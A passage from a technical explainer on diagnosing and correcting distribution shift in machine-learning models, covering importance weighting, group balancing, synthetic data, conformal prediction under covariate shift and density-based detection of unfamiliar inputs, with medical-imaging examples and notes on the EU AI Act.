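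Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the two-sample classifier most confidently assigns to the site. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough to approximate the model's accuracy well. This is an efficient way to check whether unfamiliar inputs cause errors, but it would miss a change in p(y|x) among patients who look exactly like those in the training set, so some of the labels should go to randomly chosen cases.

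Liu, Wang and colleagues show how to find where the relation between inputs and labels has changed. They fit one model to data from each of two places, weight both towards the shared distribution, and use a small decision tree to describe the inputs on which the models disagree. When the models predicted income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified people with a college education in business and educational jobs. Developers could then collect labels for that group first.

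The labels must record the outcome the hospital wants to predict. If staff at Michigan had labelled sepsis by Epic's billing codes, their labels would have had the same fault they were checking for in Epic's. By labelling the same patients under both definitions, staff can distinguish a difference in how sepsis is defined from a change in the patients.

### Deciding which problem is present

The findings point to different problems and different responses:

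| Finding | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The same record gives different features in the training and live systems | Training-serving skew | Fix the code |
| A group is rare in training, and similar cases have the same outcomes | Distributional skew or covariate shift | Collect more cases or reweight |
| A group in the operating domain is absent from training | Missing support | Collect cases, narrow the domain or abstain |
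| Outcomes have new frequencies, but cases with the same outcome look the same | Label shift | Adjust the predicted probabilities |
| Similar cases have different outcomes, beyond what new frequencies explain | Concept shift | Get new labels or record a missing variable |
| A group is common in training, but the model still fails on it | A gap in what the model learned | Change the model or its training |

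More than one row will often apply. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate statistical tests for changes in p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x), on scales that let developers compare the sizes of the changes. Software faults need fixing first, because they can look like the problem in any other row. When there are too few labels to rule out concept shift, it is safer to assume it may be present and avoid any correction that depends on its absence.

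### What law and safety standards require

The European Union's AI Act will make part of this procedure a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which follows the law as amended in July 2026, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting.

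Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases. A representative data set can still contain almost no examples of a rare lethal disease, so a provider who aimed only to match the population might leave the most dangerous gap in place. The phrase about the intended purpose gives a regulator grounds to ask for more examples. The article also lets providers meet the requirements with a combination of data sets. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but Zech and colleagues' network learned its shortcut because its training data pooled hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

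Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment. A buyer who receives a single accuracy figure should ask what mix of cases it was measured on.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

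ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no component is broken but the system's abilities fall short of what the situation requires. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It calls for testing the known hazardous scenarios and searching for unknown ones, which a table of cells cannot cover.

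Developers of such systems usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. Hodge and colleagues describe a process in which independent testers check the model before release on data that the developers kept out of training. If the model fails, the developers collect more data or redefine its requirements. Redefining them can mean excluding fog or children from the operating domain, which makes the system safer only if someone prevents it from operating in fog or around children.

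## Correcting for skew and known covariate shift

If checks show that a group is rare in the training data but that similar cases have the same outcomes in training and deployment, collecting more labelled cases from that group is the most direct remedy. It is also the only one that adds information about the group's outcomes. Weighting changes how much the existing cases count, resampling repeats or omits some of them, and a generator of synthetic images is trained to depict disease using the same labels.

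### Collecting more data where it is thin

Collecting cases can be too expensive or dangerous. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* that labelling by expert clinicians can be prohibitively expensive, or practically impossible when a condition is rare or few clinicians have the expertise. Developers cannot safely send pedestrians in front of a car in fog to photograph them, and X-raying healthy children for training data would expose them to radiation for no medical benefit. Developers can search archives or stage scenes with dummies on a closed track, but dummies do not move like pedestrians.

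Adding cases can also introduce a new fault. If all the extra images from scanner B come from an intensive care unit, most will show very ill patients, and the model may learn to treat B's style as a sign of disease, much as Zech and colleagues' network did with the hospital. The extra images should therefore include healthy and sick patients in roughly the proportions expected from B in deployment.

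### Weighting the cases already collected

Importance weighting makes each training case count in proportion to its density ratio. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training cases. Weighted training picks the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) L(f_θ(x_i), y_i).

For any fixed model, this is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, under the same two conditions as the weighted test loss.

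In the scanner example, the weights are 0.53 for A and 10 for B. For the model with a single brightness setting, the objective becomes 0.5(θ − a)² + 0.5(θ − b)², so the best θ moves from very near a to halfway between a and b. The loss on B's images falls by 72 per cent and the loss on A's rises a hundredfold from almost nothing, so the average loss at the hospital falls by 45 per cent. Reweighting redistributes the model's errors to suit the hospital's mix better, without making the model more capable.

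Weighting makes the results less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the average. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a popular rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ_i w(x_i))² / Σ_i w(x_i)².

When the weights average 1, this is n divided by the mean squared weight. For the two scanners the mean squared weight is 0.95 × 0.53² + 0.05 × 10², or about 5.26, so 10,000 training images are worth about 1,900 images drawn from the hospital's own mix. The same formula gives the value of other training sets:

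| Training set | Images from A | Images from B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, weighted | 9,500 | 500 | 1,900 |
| Most of A's images discarded | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2,900 new images, all from B | 9,500 | 3,400 | 10,000 |
| 42,600 new images in the old proportions | 49,970 | 2,630 | 10,000 |

Developers who can choose what to collect therefore need about a fifteenth as many new images.

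They can also limit the largest weights. Capping B's weight at 5 raises the effective sample size to about 3,700, but the model then trains for a hospital where a third of the images come from B, not half. Shimodaira recommends this kind of compromise for moderate samples.

Reweighting cannot correct for inputs outside the training support. If 10 per cent of the hospital's images come from scanner C, which the training set lacks, the weighted sum has no term for C. The correct weights for A and B are then 0.47 and 9, and their average over the training set is 0.9, which falls short of 1 by C's share of the images. Many programs rescale weights to average 1. This changes them back to 0.53 and 10, the weights for a hospital without scanner C, and removes the only sign that C is missing from the training set.

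### Estimating the weights

If every file records the scanner, the developers can get the weights by counting. They need an estimate when the inputs differ in many ways at once, and the odds from the classifier two-sample test provide one. If the two places supply different numbers of inputs, the odds need a correction:

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (n_train / n_use),

where c(x) is the classifier's probability that input x comes from deployment, and n_train and n_use are the numbers of inputs from each place. With 10,000 training images and 1,000 from the hospital, each place supplies 500 images from scanner B. The odds for B are therefore even, and multiplying by 10 gives the right weight.

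The estimate depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate, which is a stronger requirement than telling the two sources apart. In an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) gave about 2 per cent of inputs a probability of 1 of coming from deployment. This would have made their weights infinite, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. A classifier can also separate the two sources perfectly using something irrelevant to the outcome, such as a hospital's logo in the corner of each image. The weights are then useless, even if the lungs in the images are alike. Weighting probably would not have worked on the language-model safety data in Kumar and colleagues' study for a similar reason, because a simple classifier told their training and test prompts apart almost without error.

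Direct density-ratio estimation fits a function v(x) to the ratio itself. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other works badly where p_train is small, because a tiny error in the denominator produces a large one in the ratio. The least-squares version of the direct method minimises the average squared difference between v(x) and w(x) over the training distribution. Although w(x) is unknown, expanding the square leaves only quantities that the developers can estimate:

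½ E_train[(v(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_train[v(x)²] − E_use[v(x)] + constant.

The middle step uses the fact that averaging v(x)w(x) over training equals averaging v(x) over deployment. With one value of v for each scanner, the minimum is at v = 0.53 for one and v = 10 for the other. Another method, KLIEP, chooses v so that p_train(x)v(x) is as close as possible to p_use(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

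Neither approach detects a change in p(y|x), so if the hospital defines pneumonia differently, a model trained with accurate weights will still learn the wrong definition.

### Why weighting fades in large networks

Importance weighting was developed for models too simple to fit every training example, but a large neural network can often fit its whole training set. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks early in training. After enough passes through the data, the networks classified about the same share of test images as dogs regardless of the weights.

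A huge change in the weighting also made little difference to how the networks labelled individual images. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 per cent of models that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The first figure is slightly inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine starting points for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness.

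The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, explains this. Once an image is well on the correct side of the boundary between two classes, its loss is close to exp(−m), where m is the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. Multiplying by a weight w gives

w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight of 10 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.3. Early in training, that is a lot. But a network that classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing and a fixed 2.3 eventually stops mattering.

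Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When a linear classifier is trained on data that a straight boundary can separate, it approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights can't move that boundary. Giving an image a weight of 10 is equivalent to including ten copies of it, and the gap doesn't change because the copies are all in the same place.

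They argue that weighting fails because of the loss function, not the size of the network. If the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the margin, instead of exponentially, the weighted loss is w/m = 1/(m/w). A weight of 10 then has the same effect on the loss as dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin becomes. In their experiments, weighting worked with this kind of loss even in networks that fitted all their training data, and test accuracy was up to 9 per cent better than with weighted cross-entropy.

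However, the best weights were no longer the density ratios. In the simple setting that Wang and colleagues analysed mathematically, the weight on the rare class should grow with the cube of the imbalance, so a class outnumbered ten to one needs a weight of about 1,000. For real images, they chose the exponent by testing values on held-out data. The method is a promising alternative, but developers have to tune the weight rather than calculate it.

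The fading of the weights' effect also matters less when training is short. Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model, on the task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers typically adapt BERT to a new task in three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 passes to settle. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) also restored some of the effect, because it stops the scores from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. The strength of the correction then depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

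Developers can choose when to stop training by calculating the weighted error on held-back images. Although the weights lose their effect as a network trains, they still work for evaluating the finished network, so the weighted test error is a valid estimate of error in use. Wang and colleagues stopped training at the best weighted accuracy on held-back data, which improved test accuracy with both kinds of loss.

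### Balancing groups and training for the worst-off

A vendor that sells to many hospitals may not know the mix of cases at any of them. It can instead train for the group on which the model does worst, by minimising

max_k E[ L(f_θ(x), y) | group k ].

The loss under a mix of the groups is a weighted average of their separate losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, however the proportions change. This holds as long as the distribution within each group stays the same and the list of groups covers everyone.

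Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, changes the group weights during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) give the rule in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the weight of group k by exp(ν R_k), where R_k is the group's current loss and ν controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if scanners A and B start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.04 and 0.16, and ν is 1, B's weight rises to 53 per cent after one step and 77 per cent after ten.

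This is useful if giving B more weight reduces B's loss. If B's images are so blurred that no model could do better, the algorithm keeps adding weight to B and lowers accuracy on A without improving it on B. Wrong labels in one group can have the same effect. Before using the method, developers should find out why the worst group has the highest loss.

Zhai and colleagues report that, without regularisation, group DRO's performance on new data also eventually falls to that of ordinary training. They prove that for linear models and very wide networks trained on a squared loss, any scheme that reweights the training cases converges to almost the same model as unweighted training if each case's weight converges to a value above zero. When they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ordinary training, importance weighting and group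 DRO all ended at the same parameters. They also show that a penalty on the parameters changes this result only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

Resampling is simpler. Developers can repeat cases from the rare group or discard cases from the common one until the groups are the same size. Repeating cases is equivalent to weighting them, so its effect can fade in the same way. Discarding cases cuts the scanner data in the earlier table to 1,000 images, while weighting would preserve the equivalent of 1,900, provided the weights work. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing images from one class clearly affected the network's answers, but weights meant to counteract the imbalance did not.

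*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce the error of the worst group when the data have heavy tails (extreme examples are fairly common). The likely intuition is that a boundary with the widest gap depends on the most extreme examples of each group, and a group of 9,500 will contain more extreme examples than a group of 500. Discarding most of the larger group removes this advantage.

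Simple methods have also done well in benchmark comparisons. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared elaborate methods with balancing classes or groups by discarding or reweighting data. Balancing matched the best of the elaborate methods in accuracy on the worst-performing group, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Wang and colleagues found that discarding data was a strong baseline on both of their image collections. It makes sense to try balancing first and to ask anyone who proposes a more complicated method to compare it with balancing.

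Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. It therefore makes sense for developers who can label only some of their data to start with the validation set. Discarding examples from the larger group to balance the data is impractical when the rare group is tiny, because balancing a group of 20 images against one other group leaves only 40.

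Balancing the classes creates a label shift on purpose, and the developers have to undo it in the predicted probabilities:

p_use(y|x) ∝ p_balanced(y|x) × p_use(y) / p_balanced(y).

In the earlier rare-disease example, this means dividing each patient's odds by 99. The same formula corrects for label shift between hospitals if the new frequencies are known. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, warns against using it for pure covariate shift, where p(y|x) is already right and adjusting it can distort the model.

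### Synthetic examples for thin groups

Generative models can enlarge a group in the training data without data from more patients. Ktena and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps. They first trained a diffusion model on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones. They then used it to generate images with a given diagnosis, and in some versions a given hospital or patient group as well. They sampled the hospitals or groups equally but kept each disease at its original frequency. Finally, they trained a diagnostic model on both the real and synthetic images.

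In the first of three tasks, the model had to detect breast cancer cells in images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain tissue differently. The researchers had 455,954 labelled image patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones from three hospitals, and kept two other hospitals for validation and testing. Synthetic images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy at the test hospital by 48.5 per cent relative to a basic model, but by only 3.2 per cent relative to random colour changes alone. Most of the gain was therefore available from the colour changes, which take much less computation. The synthetic images helped most when some hospitals had few labels, where they could match other methods that used 100 times as many labels.

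The second task was to recognise five conditions on chest X-rays. Ktena and colleagues trained both models on 201,055 images from one collection and tested the diagnostic model on 17,723 from another. The average AUC rose by 5.2 per cent in relative terms, and the gap in the model's performance between men and women shrank by 44.6 per cent.

The third task used photographs of 27 skin conditions, with labelled training images from 16,530 cases in the United States. In one experiment, the researchers limited one sex to at most 100 training images. Adding synthetic images generated for a specified diagnosis and sex raised the share of high-risk cancers the model detected by 27.3 per cent on similar patients and by 63.5 per cent on images from Australia. The researchers had already trained the diffusion model on unlabelled Australian images, so the second result doesn't show how well the method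 would work in a country from which they had no images.

These results suggest that a generator can help when labels are scarce. Unlabelled images show what a group's images look like but not which patients are ill, so the generator can combine that appearance with what it has learned about the disease from better-represented groups. In the scanner example, it could learn B's style from unlabelled images and pneumonia from A's labelled ones, then produce images of pneumonia in B's style. It may also help by giving the diagnostic model more varied images than the original ones, which would explain some of the gain on X-rays, where there were no unlabelled images from the second collection.

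The combination is only right if the disease looks the same in both groups apart from style. If B's lower resolution hides small shadows, the generator may add shadows that would never appear in B's images. If a skin cancer looks different on darker skin and the training set has few examples of it, the synthetic images may show the lighter-skin version in a darker colour. Each image is labelled with the disease the generator was asked for, so these images will look like confirmed cases of something that doesn't occur. Training on more of them would make the model more confident but no more accurate.

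In Ktena and colleagues' study, dermatologists diagnosed the synthetic images about as accurately as real ones. That is good evidence that the images show recognisable disease, but weaker evidence that they include the unusual forms missing from an underrepresented group's data. The researchers don't propose the method as a replacement for collecting representative data. Testing still requires real cases from the group, because a test on synthetic images would repeat the generator's mistakes.

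### Prediction sets under covariate shift

A system can also use conformal prediction, which works with almost any model, to report a range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a model μ predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The developers take labelled cases that they did not use for training and calculate each error |y − μ(x)|. To get 90 per cent coverage, they find a value q that about 90 per cent of the errors don't exceed, and report μ(x) ± q for each new patient. If the new patients come from the same distribution as the labelled cases, the range contains the true stay for at least 90 per cent of them, however bad the model is, but a worse model produces wider ranges.

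Tibshirani and colleagues extended this to covariate shift by weighting the errors. For a new input x, error i gets the weight

w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)),

and the remaining weight, w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)), goes to an error of infinite size, because the new patient's own error is unknown. Taking the weighted 1 − α quantile of these errors gives a set C(x) with the guarantee

P_use( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

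The infinite error widens the range for inputs that are rare in the labelled data. With 95 labelled cases from scanner A and 5 from B, the weights add up to 100. A new case from B adds a weight of 10, so 10/110, or 9 per cent, of the total weight is on infinity. At 90 per cent coverage the range is still finite, but at 95 per cent it includes every possible answer, so the system in effect abstains. With 1,000 labelled cases in the same proportions, the share on infinity falls to 1 per cent, and the range is finite at both coverage levels.

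The guarantee holds only if the density ratios are correct, p(y|x) is unchanged, and the training distribution has support wherever the deployment distribution does. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the deployment distribution must also be fixed in advance and independent of the training data. That condition fails if doctors use the model's predictions to decide which patients to run it on next.

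Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift in two of the five input variables. The target was 90 per cent coverage. Average coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data was 82.2 per cent without weights, 90.8 per cent with the true weights, and 91.0 per cent with weights from a classifier. This was a favourable test, because one of the two classifiers had exactly the right mathematical form for the shift, and because estimating a ratio is much easier for five variables than for whole images.

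Coverage is also an average over all cases. At the hospital with an even mix of scanners, 90 per cent overall could mean 98 per cent on A and 82 per cent on B. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method that guarantees coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, must give infinitely wide ranges. Developers can guarantee coverage on each scanner by calibrating separately for each one, but they need enough labelled cases from both.

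Because the correction depends on correct weights, Choi gives a procedure for checking them on new, unlabelled inputs. Before seeing these inputs, the developers list the averages that the weighted training data should match, such as mean age or the share of images from scanner B, and set a tolerance for each. As inputs arrive, the developers calculate a range for each average that remains valid however often they check it. They confirm the weights only when every range lies entirely within its tolerance. If any average is actually out of tolerance, the probability that they ever confirm the weights is at most a chosen level, such as 5 per cent.

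Confirming that B's share is within 5 percentage points of the expected 50 per cent takes at least about 4,200 images by the simplest of Choi's formulas, even if the observed share is exactly 50 per cent. Other formulas can require fewer. The training averages are also uncertain, so a small training sample may make confirmation impossible at the tolerance the developers want.

The result covers only the averages on the list. In one of Choi's simulations, the weights corrected 5 of 20 variables and left the other 15 wrong. The procedure always confirmed the weights when it checked only those 5 variables, but never when it checked all 20. For prediction sets, the list should therefore include whatever affects the size of the model's errors.

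Another simulation shows the cost of incomplete weights. Choi fitted a straight-line model to a curved relation, shifted the inputs, and aimed for 90 per cent coverage:

| Use of weights | Coverage (%) | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 3.66 |
| Incomplete weights in calibration | 83.8 | 4.06 |
| Correct weights in calibration | 90.2 | 5.81 |
| Correct weights in training and calibration | 90.3 | 3.77 |

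Incomplete weights closed little of the gap in coverage, while correct weights closed it but made the ranges much wider until Choi also used the weights in training. Weighted training works best when the model is too simple to fit all the data, as the straight-line model is. All of these results come from simulated data, so the procedure's usefulness on medical images or records is still unknown.

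Like any check on inputs alone, the procedure cannot detect a change in p(y|x), so checking coverage directly still requires some known outcomes. If 300 randomly chosen patients have known outcomes and the true coverage is 90 per cent, the share of prediction sets that contain the true outcome will usually be between about 87 and 93 per cent. A share of 80 per cent would be a clear sign that the weights, or the assumption behind them, are wrong.

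## Using a density model to flag unfamiliar inputs

Reweighting cannot correct for images from scanner C, because the training set has none. The hospital can still protect those patients if the system detects such images and passes them to a radiologist. A classifier alone can't do this reliably. It estimates p(y|x), and its probabilities for the possible diagnoses add up to 1 for any image, even a photograph of a shoe. Judging whether the training set contained similar images requires a second model that estimates p_train(x).

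### Bishop's proposal

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed one obstacle to using neural networks in industry, the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error. He studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and used a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines to test a procedure for measuring novelty.

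The approach pairs the predictor with a density model, which developers fit to the same training inputs without their outcomes. The system gives its prediction only if

log p_train(x) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Taking the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and doesn't change the order of the scores. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing generative models for this purpose. At about the same time, Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, recommended a similar pairing for equipment monitors that may meet kinds of fault missing from their training data.

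Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes an older rule, the "reject option", in which a system abstains when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. This rule deals with ambiguous inputs. If half of all patients with a certain faint shadow have pneumonia, the right probability is 50 per cent, however many such images are in the training set. The density rule deals with inputs for which the probabilities themselves may be wrong. Each rule can miss inputs that the other catches. The density rule may accept the faint shadow because it is very common in the training set, and the reject option may accept an image from scanner C because the system gives it a confidence of 99 per cent.

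### When a density threshold is the best test

Let p_new(x) be the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. For any chosen rate of false alarms, the test that catches the most unfamiliar inputs flags x when the likelihood ratio

p_new(x) / p_train(x)

exceeds a constant. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The difficulty is that nobody knows p_new before release. As Zhang and Wischik (2022) explain in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Bishop suggested treating it as a constant u, which expresses the idea that unfamiliar inputs could turn up almost anywhere. The ratio is then u / p_train(x). It is large exactly where p_train(x) is small, so a threshold on the density is the best possible test. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that under this assumption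 the density also gives the highest possible AUC.

The uniform assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because a density threshold is the best test whenever the likelihood ratio falls as p_train(x) rises. For example, the threshold is still optimal if the training inputs follow a bell curve and the unfamiliar ones follow a wider bell curve around the same centre.

A density threshold is not always the best test. Suppose that average brightness follows a bell curve across the training images, and that a new scanner's images have the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best test flags only bright images and catches 91 per cent of the new scanner's images. A density threshold catches 85 per cent, because it also flags very dark images, which are equally rare in training. A density threshold can even miss every unfamiliar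 input. *FLatS* (2023) gives a toy example in which the unfamiliar inputs cluster tightly around the most common training value, so the inputs with the highest training density are the most suspicious and the threshold flags none of them. A version of this problem occurs in image models.

Whether inputs are uniformly distributed also depends on how one measures them. Lesions with uniformly distributed diameters do not have uniformly distributed areas. Järve and colleagues show that changing the scale alone can turn a high-density point into a low-density one. A change of scale doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

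Developers who have examples of unfamiliar inputs can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), several published methods amount to this when they have enough data. These methods depend on the choice of examples, so a detector that has learned to recognise children's scans may still fail to flag images from scanner C.

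*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out that no test can be perfect if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, if a model was trained on adult scans, a detector can't flag a tall fifteen-year-old's scan that looks like a small adult's without also flagging small adults.

### How each type of model scores an input

The simplest common density model is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clusters:

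p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k).

Here π_k is the weight of cluster k, μ_k its centre and Σ_k its covariance matrix, which describes its width and orientation. An input gets a high density if it is close to the centre of a heavily weighted cluster. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) modelled normal states with a mixture, adding clusters during training, and used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. Mixtures suit records with a few dozen variables. With 20 variables, each covariance matrix has 210 separate entries, but with 10,000 pixels it has about 50 million, so developers usually fit mixtures to a shorter summary of an image.

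An autoregressive model predicts each part of the input from the parts before it, such as each pixel from those above and to the left. The score is the sum of the log probabilities:

log p(x) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

The exact log-likelihood of an image under the fitted model is a sum with one term per pixel. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a suspicious five-by-five patch contributes only 25 terms, so ordinary variation in the others can easily hide its effect.

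A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns an image into a range of plausible short codes z, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Calculating p(x) would mean averaging over every possible code, so developers use a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Here, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for the image, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution over codes. The first term is low when the decoder reproduces the image badly, and the second lowers the score when the codes are unusual under p(z). The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood varies between images, so the two may rank images differently.

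A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that transforms the inputs into points z = f(x) with a simple distribution p_Z, usually a bell curve in many dimensions. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the original input:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f expands or compresses the space around x. If f divides a measurement by 10, a range 10 units wide becomes 1 unit wide but contains the same probability, so the density per original unit is a tenth of the density per new unit. The formula is exact, but developers have to restrict the network to invertible functions whose determinants take little computation.

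Diffusion models offer two kinds of score, the first of which is a likelihood. Training provides a lower bound on it, as with a VAE. Järve and colleagues calculate a closer value by following an input along a smooth, deterministic path to pure noise. They add the log density of the endpoint to the total expansion or compression along the path, a continuous version of the formula for flows. They call the result exact, though its precision depends on the numerical method.

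The second kind is a reconstruction error. Developers add noise to an image, have the diffusion model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on chest X-rays should restore a chest X-ray well and a hand X-ray badly. The optimality argument doesn't apply to this error because it is not a density, so how well it detects unfamiliar inputs has to be tested empirically.

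An exact likelihood is exact only for the fitted model, which may be a poor estimate of p_train. Järve and colleagues fitted several density models to features that an image classifier extracted from photographs. When the familiar images came from a ten-class collection and the unfamiliar ones from similar collections, the diffusion model's likelihood had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for a single Gaussian and 0.63 for a Gaussian mixture. With a 200-class collection, the diffusion model's AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance, while the single Gaussian's was 0.71. The diffusion model took about 19 hours to train on that collection, and the Gaussian took less than a minute. The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small, or needed longer training, to capture 200 classes. It therefore makes sense to try a simple density model first and compare more complex ones with it.

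### Setting the threshold

After fitting the density model, the developers score familiar inputs that they held back from training. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold so that this share of the held-back inputs scores below it. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of a threshold that passes 95 per cent of familiar inputs. With 1,000 held-back images, the developers would then flag any new image that scores below the 50th-lowest held-back score.

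This controls the false-alarm rate even if the density model is bad. A new image from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5 per cent. That figure is an average over possible sets of held-back images. For any one set, the rate will usually be between 3.7 and 6.4 per cent.

The images used to set the threshold must be independent, so they can't be a thousand frames from one drive. They must also be images the density model wasn't trained on, because an overfitted model gives its training images higher scores. Järve and colleagues saw signs of this on a collection of 100 classes, where the scores of familiar test images diverged from those of the training images. A threshold based on the training scores would have raised too many false alarms.

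Developers can't calculate the detection rate in the same way, because it depends on inputs they don't have. They can collect stand-ins, such as children's scans or images from other scanners, and report the rate for each kind. A high rate on hand X-rays is weak evidence that the model will flag images from an unfamiliar chest scanner, since hands are much easier to recognise as different.

Developers also need a fallback for the cases on which the system abstains. A hospital can send these cases to a radiologist. Bishop (1995) suggests using a fast, simple classifier for most inputs and a slower, more sophisticated one for the rest. This helps with unfamiliar inputs only if the second model was trained on similar ones. A car needs a fallback that works within seconds, such as slowing down, because a driver may take longer to respond.

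### How many alarms are right

The fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1 per cent are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 90 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so about 15 per cent of the 585 alarms are correct. If a radiologist needs five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes almost 49 hours of work a day.

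As with alerts for a disease, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common the target is, even when the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same:

| Unfamiliar inputs per 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2 |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate means missing more unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, reducing the false-alarm rate from about 5 to 1 per cent lowers the detection rate from 90 to 73 per cent. With 100 unfamiliar inputs among 10,000, the system would then raise 172 alarms, 73 of them correct, and miss 27 unfamiliar inputs instead of 10.

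A detector this good is also hard to obtain. Assuming the same bell curves, catching 90 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. At that false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would catch only about 57 per cent. In Järve and colleagues' test with ten classes, none of the nine detectors compared, including six established methods, exceeded an AUC of 0.91 on similar-looking images.

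### Why skew makes rare patients look unfamiliar

A density score can identify a single input that looks unlike the training data. It is no help with a change in p(y|x), which can leave every input looking ordinary. It doesn't repair skew either, because the density model adds no information about the outcomes of rare cases. In fact, it inherits the skew. The training distribution is a mixture of its groups,

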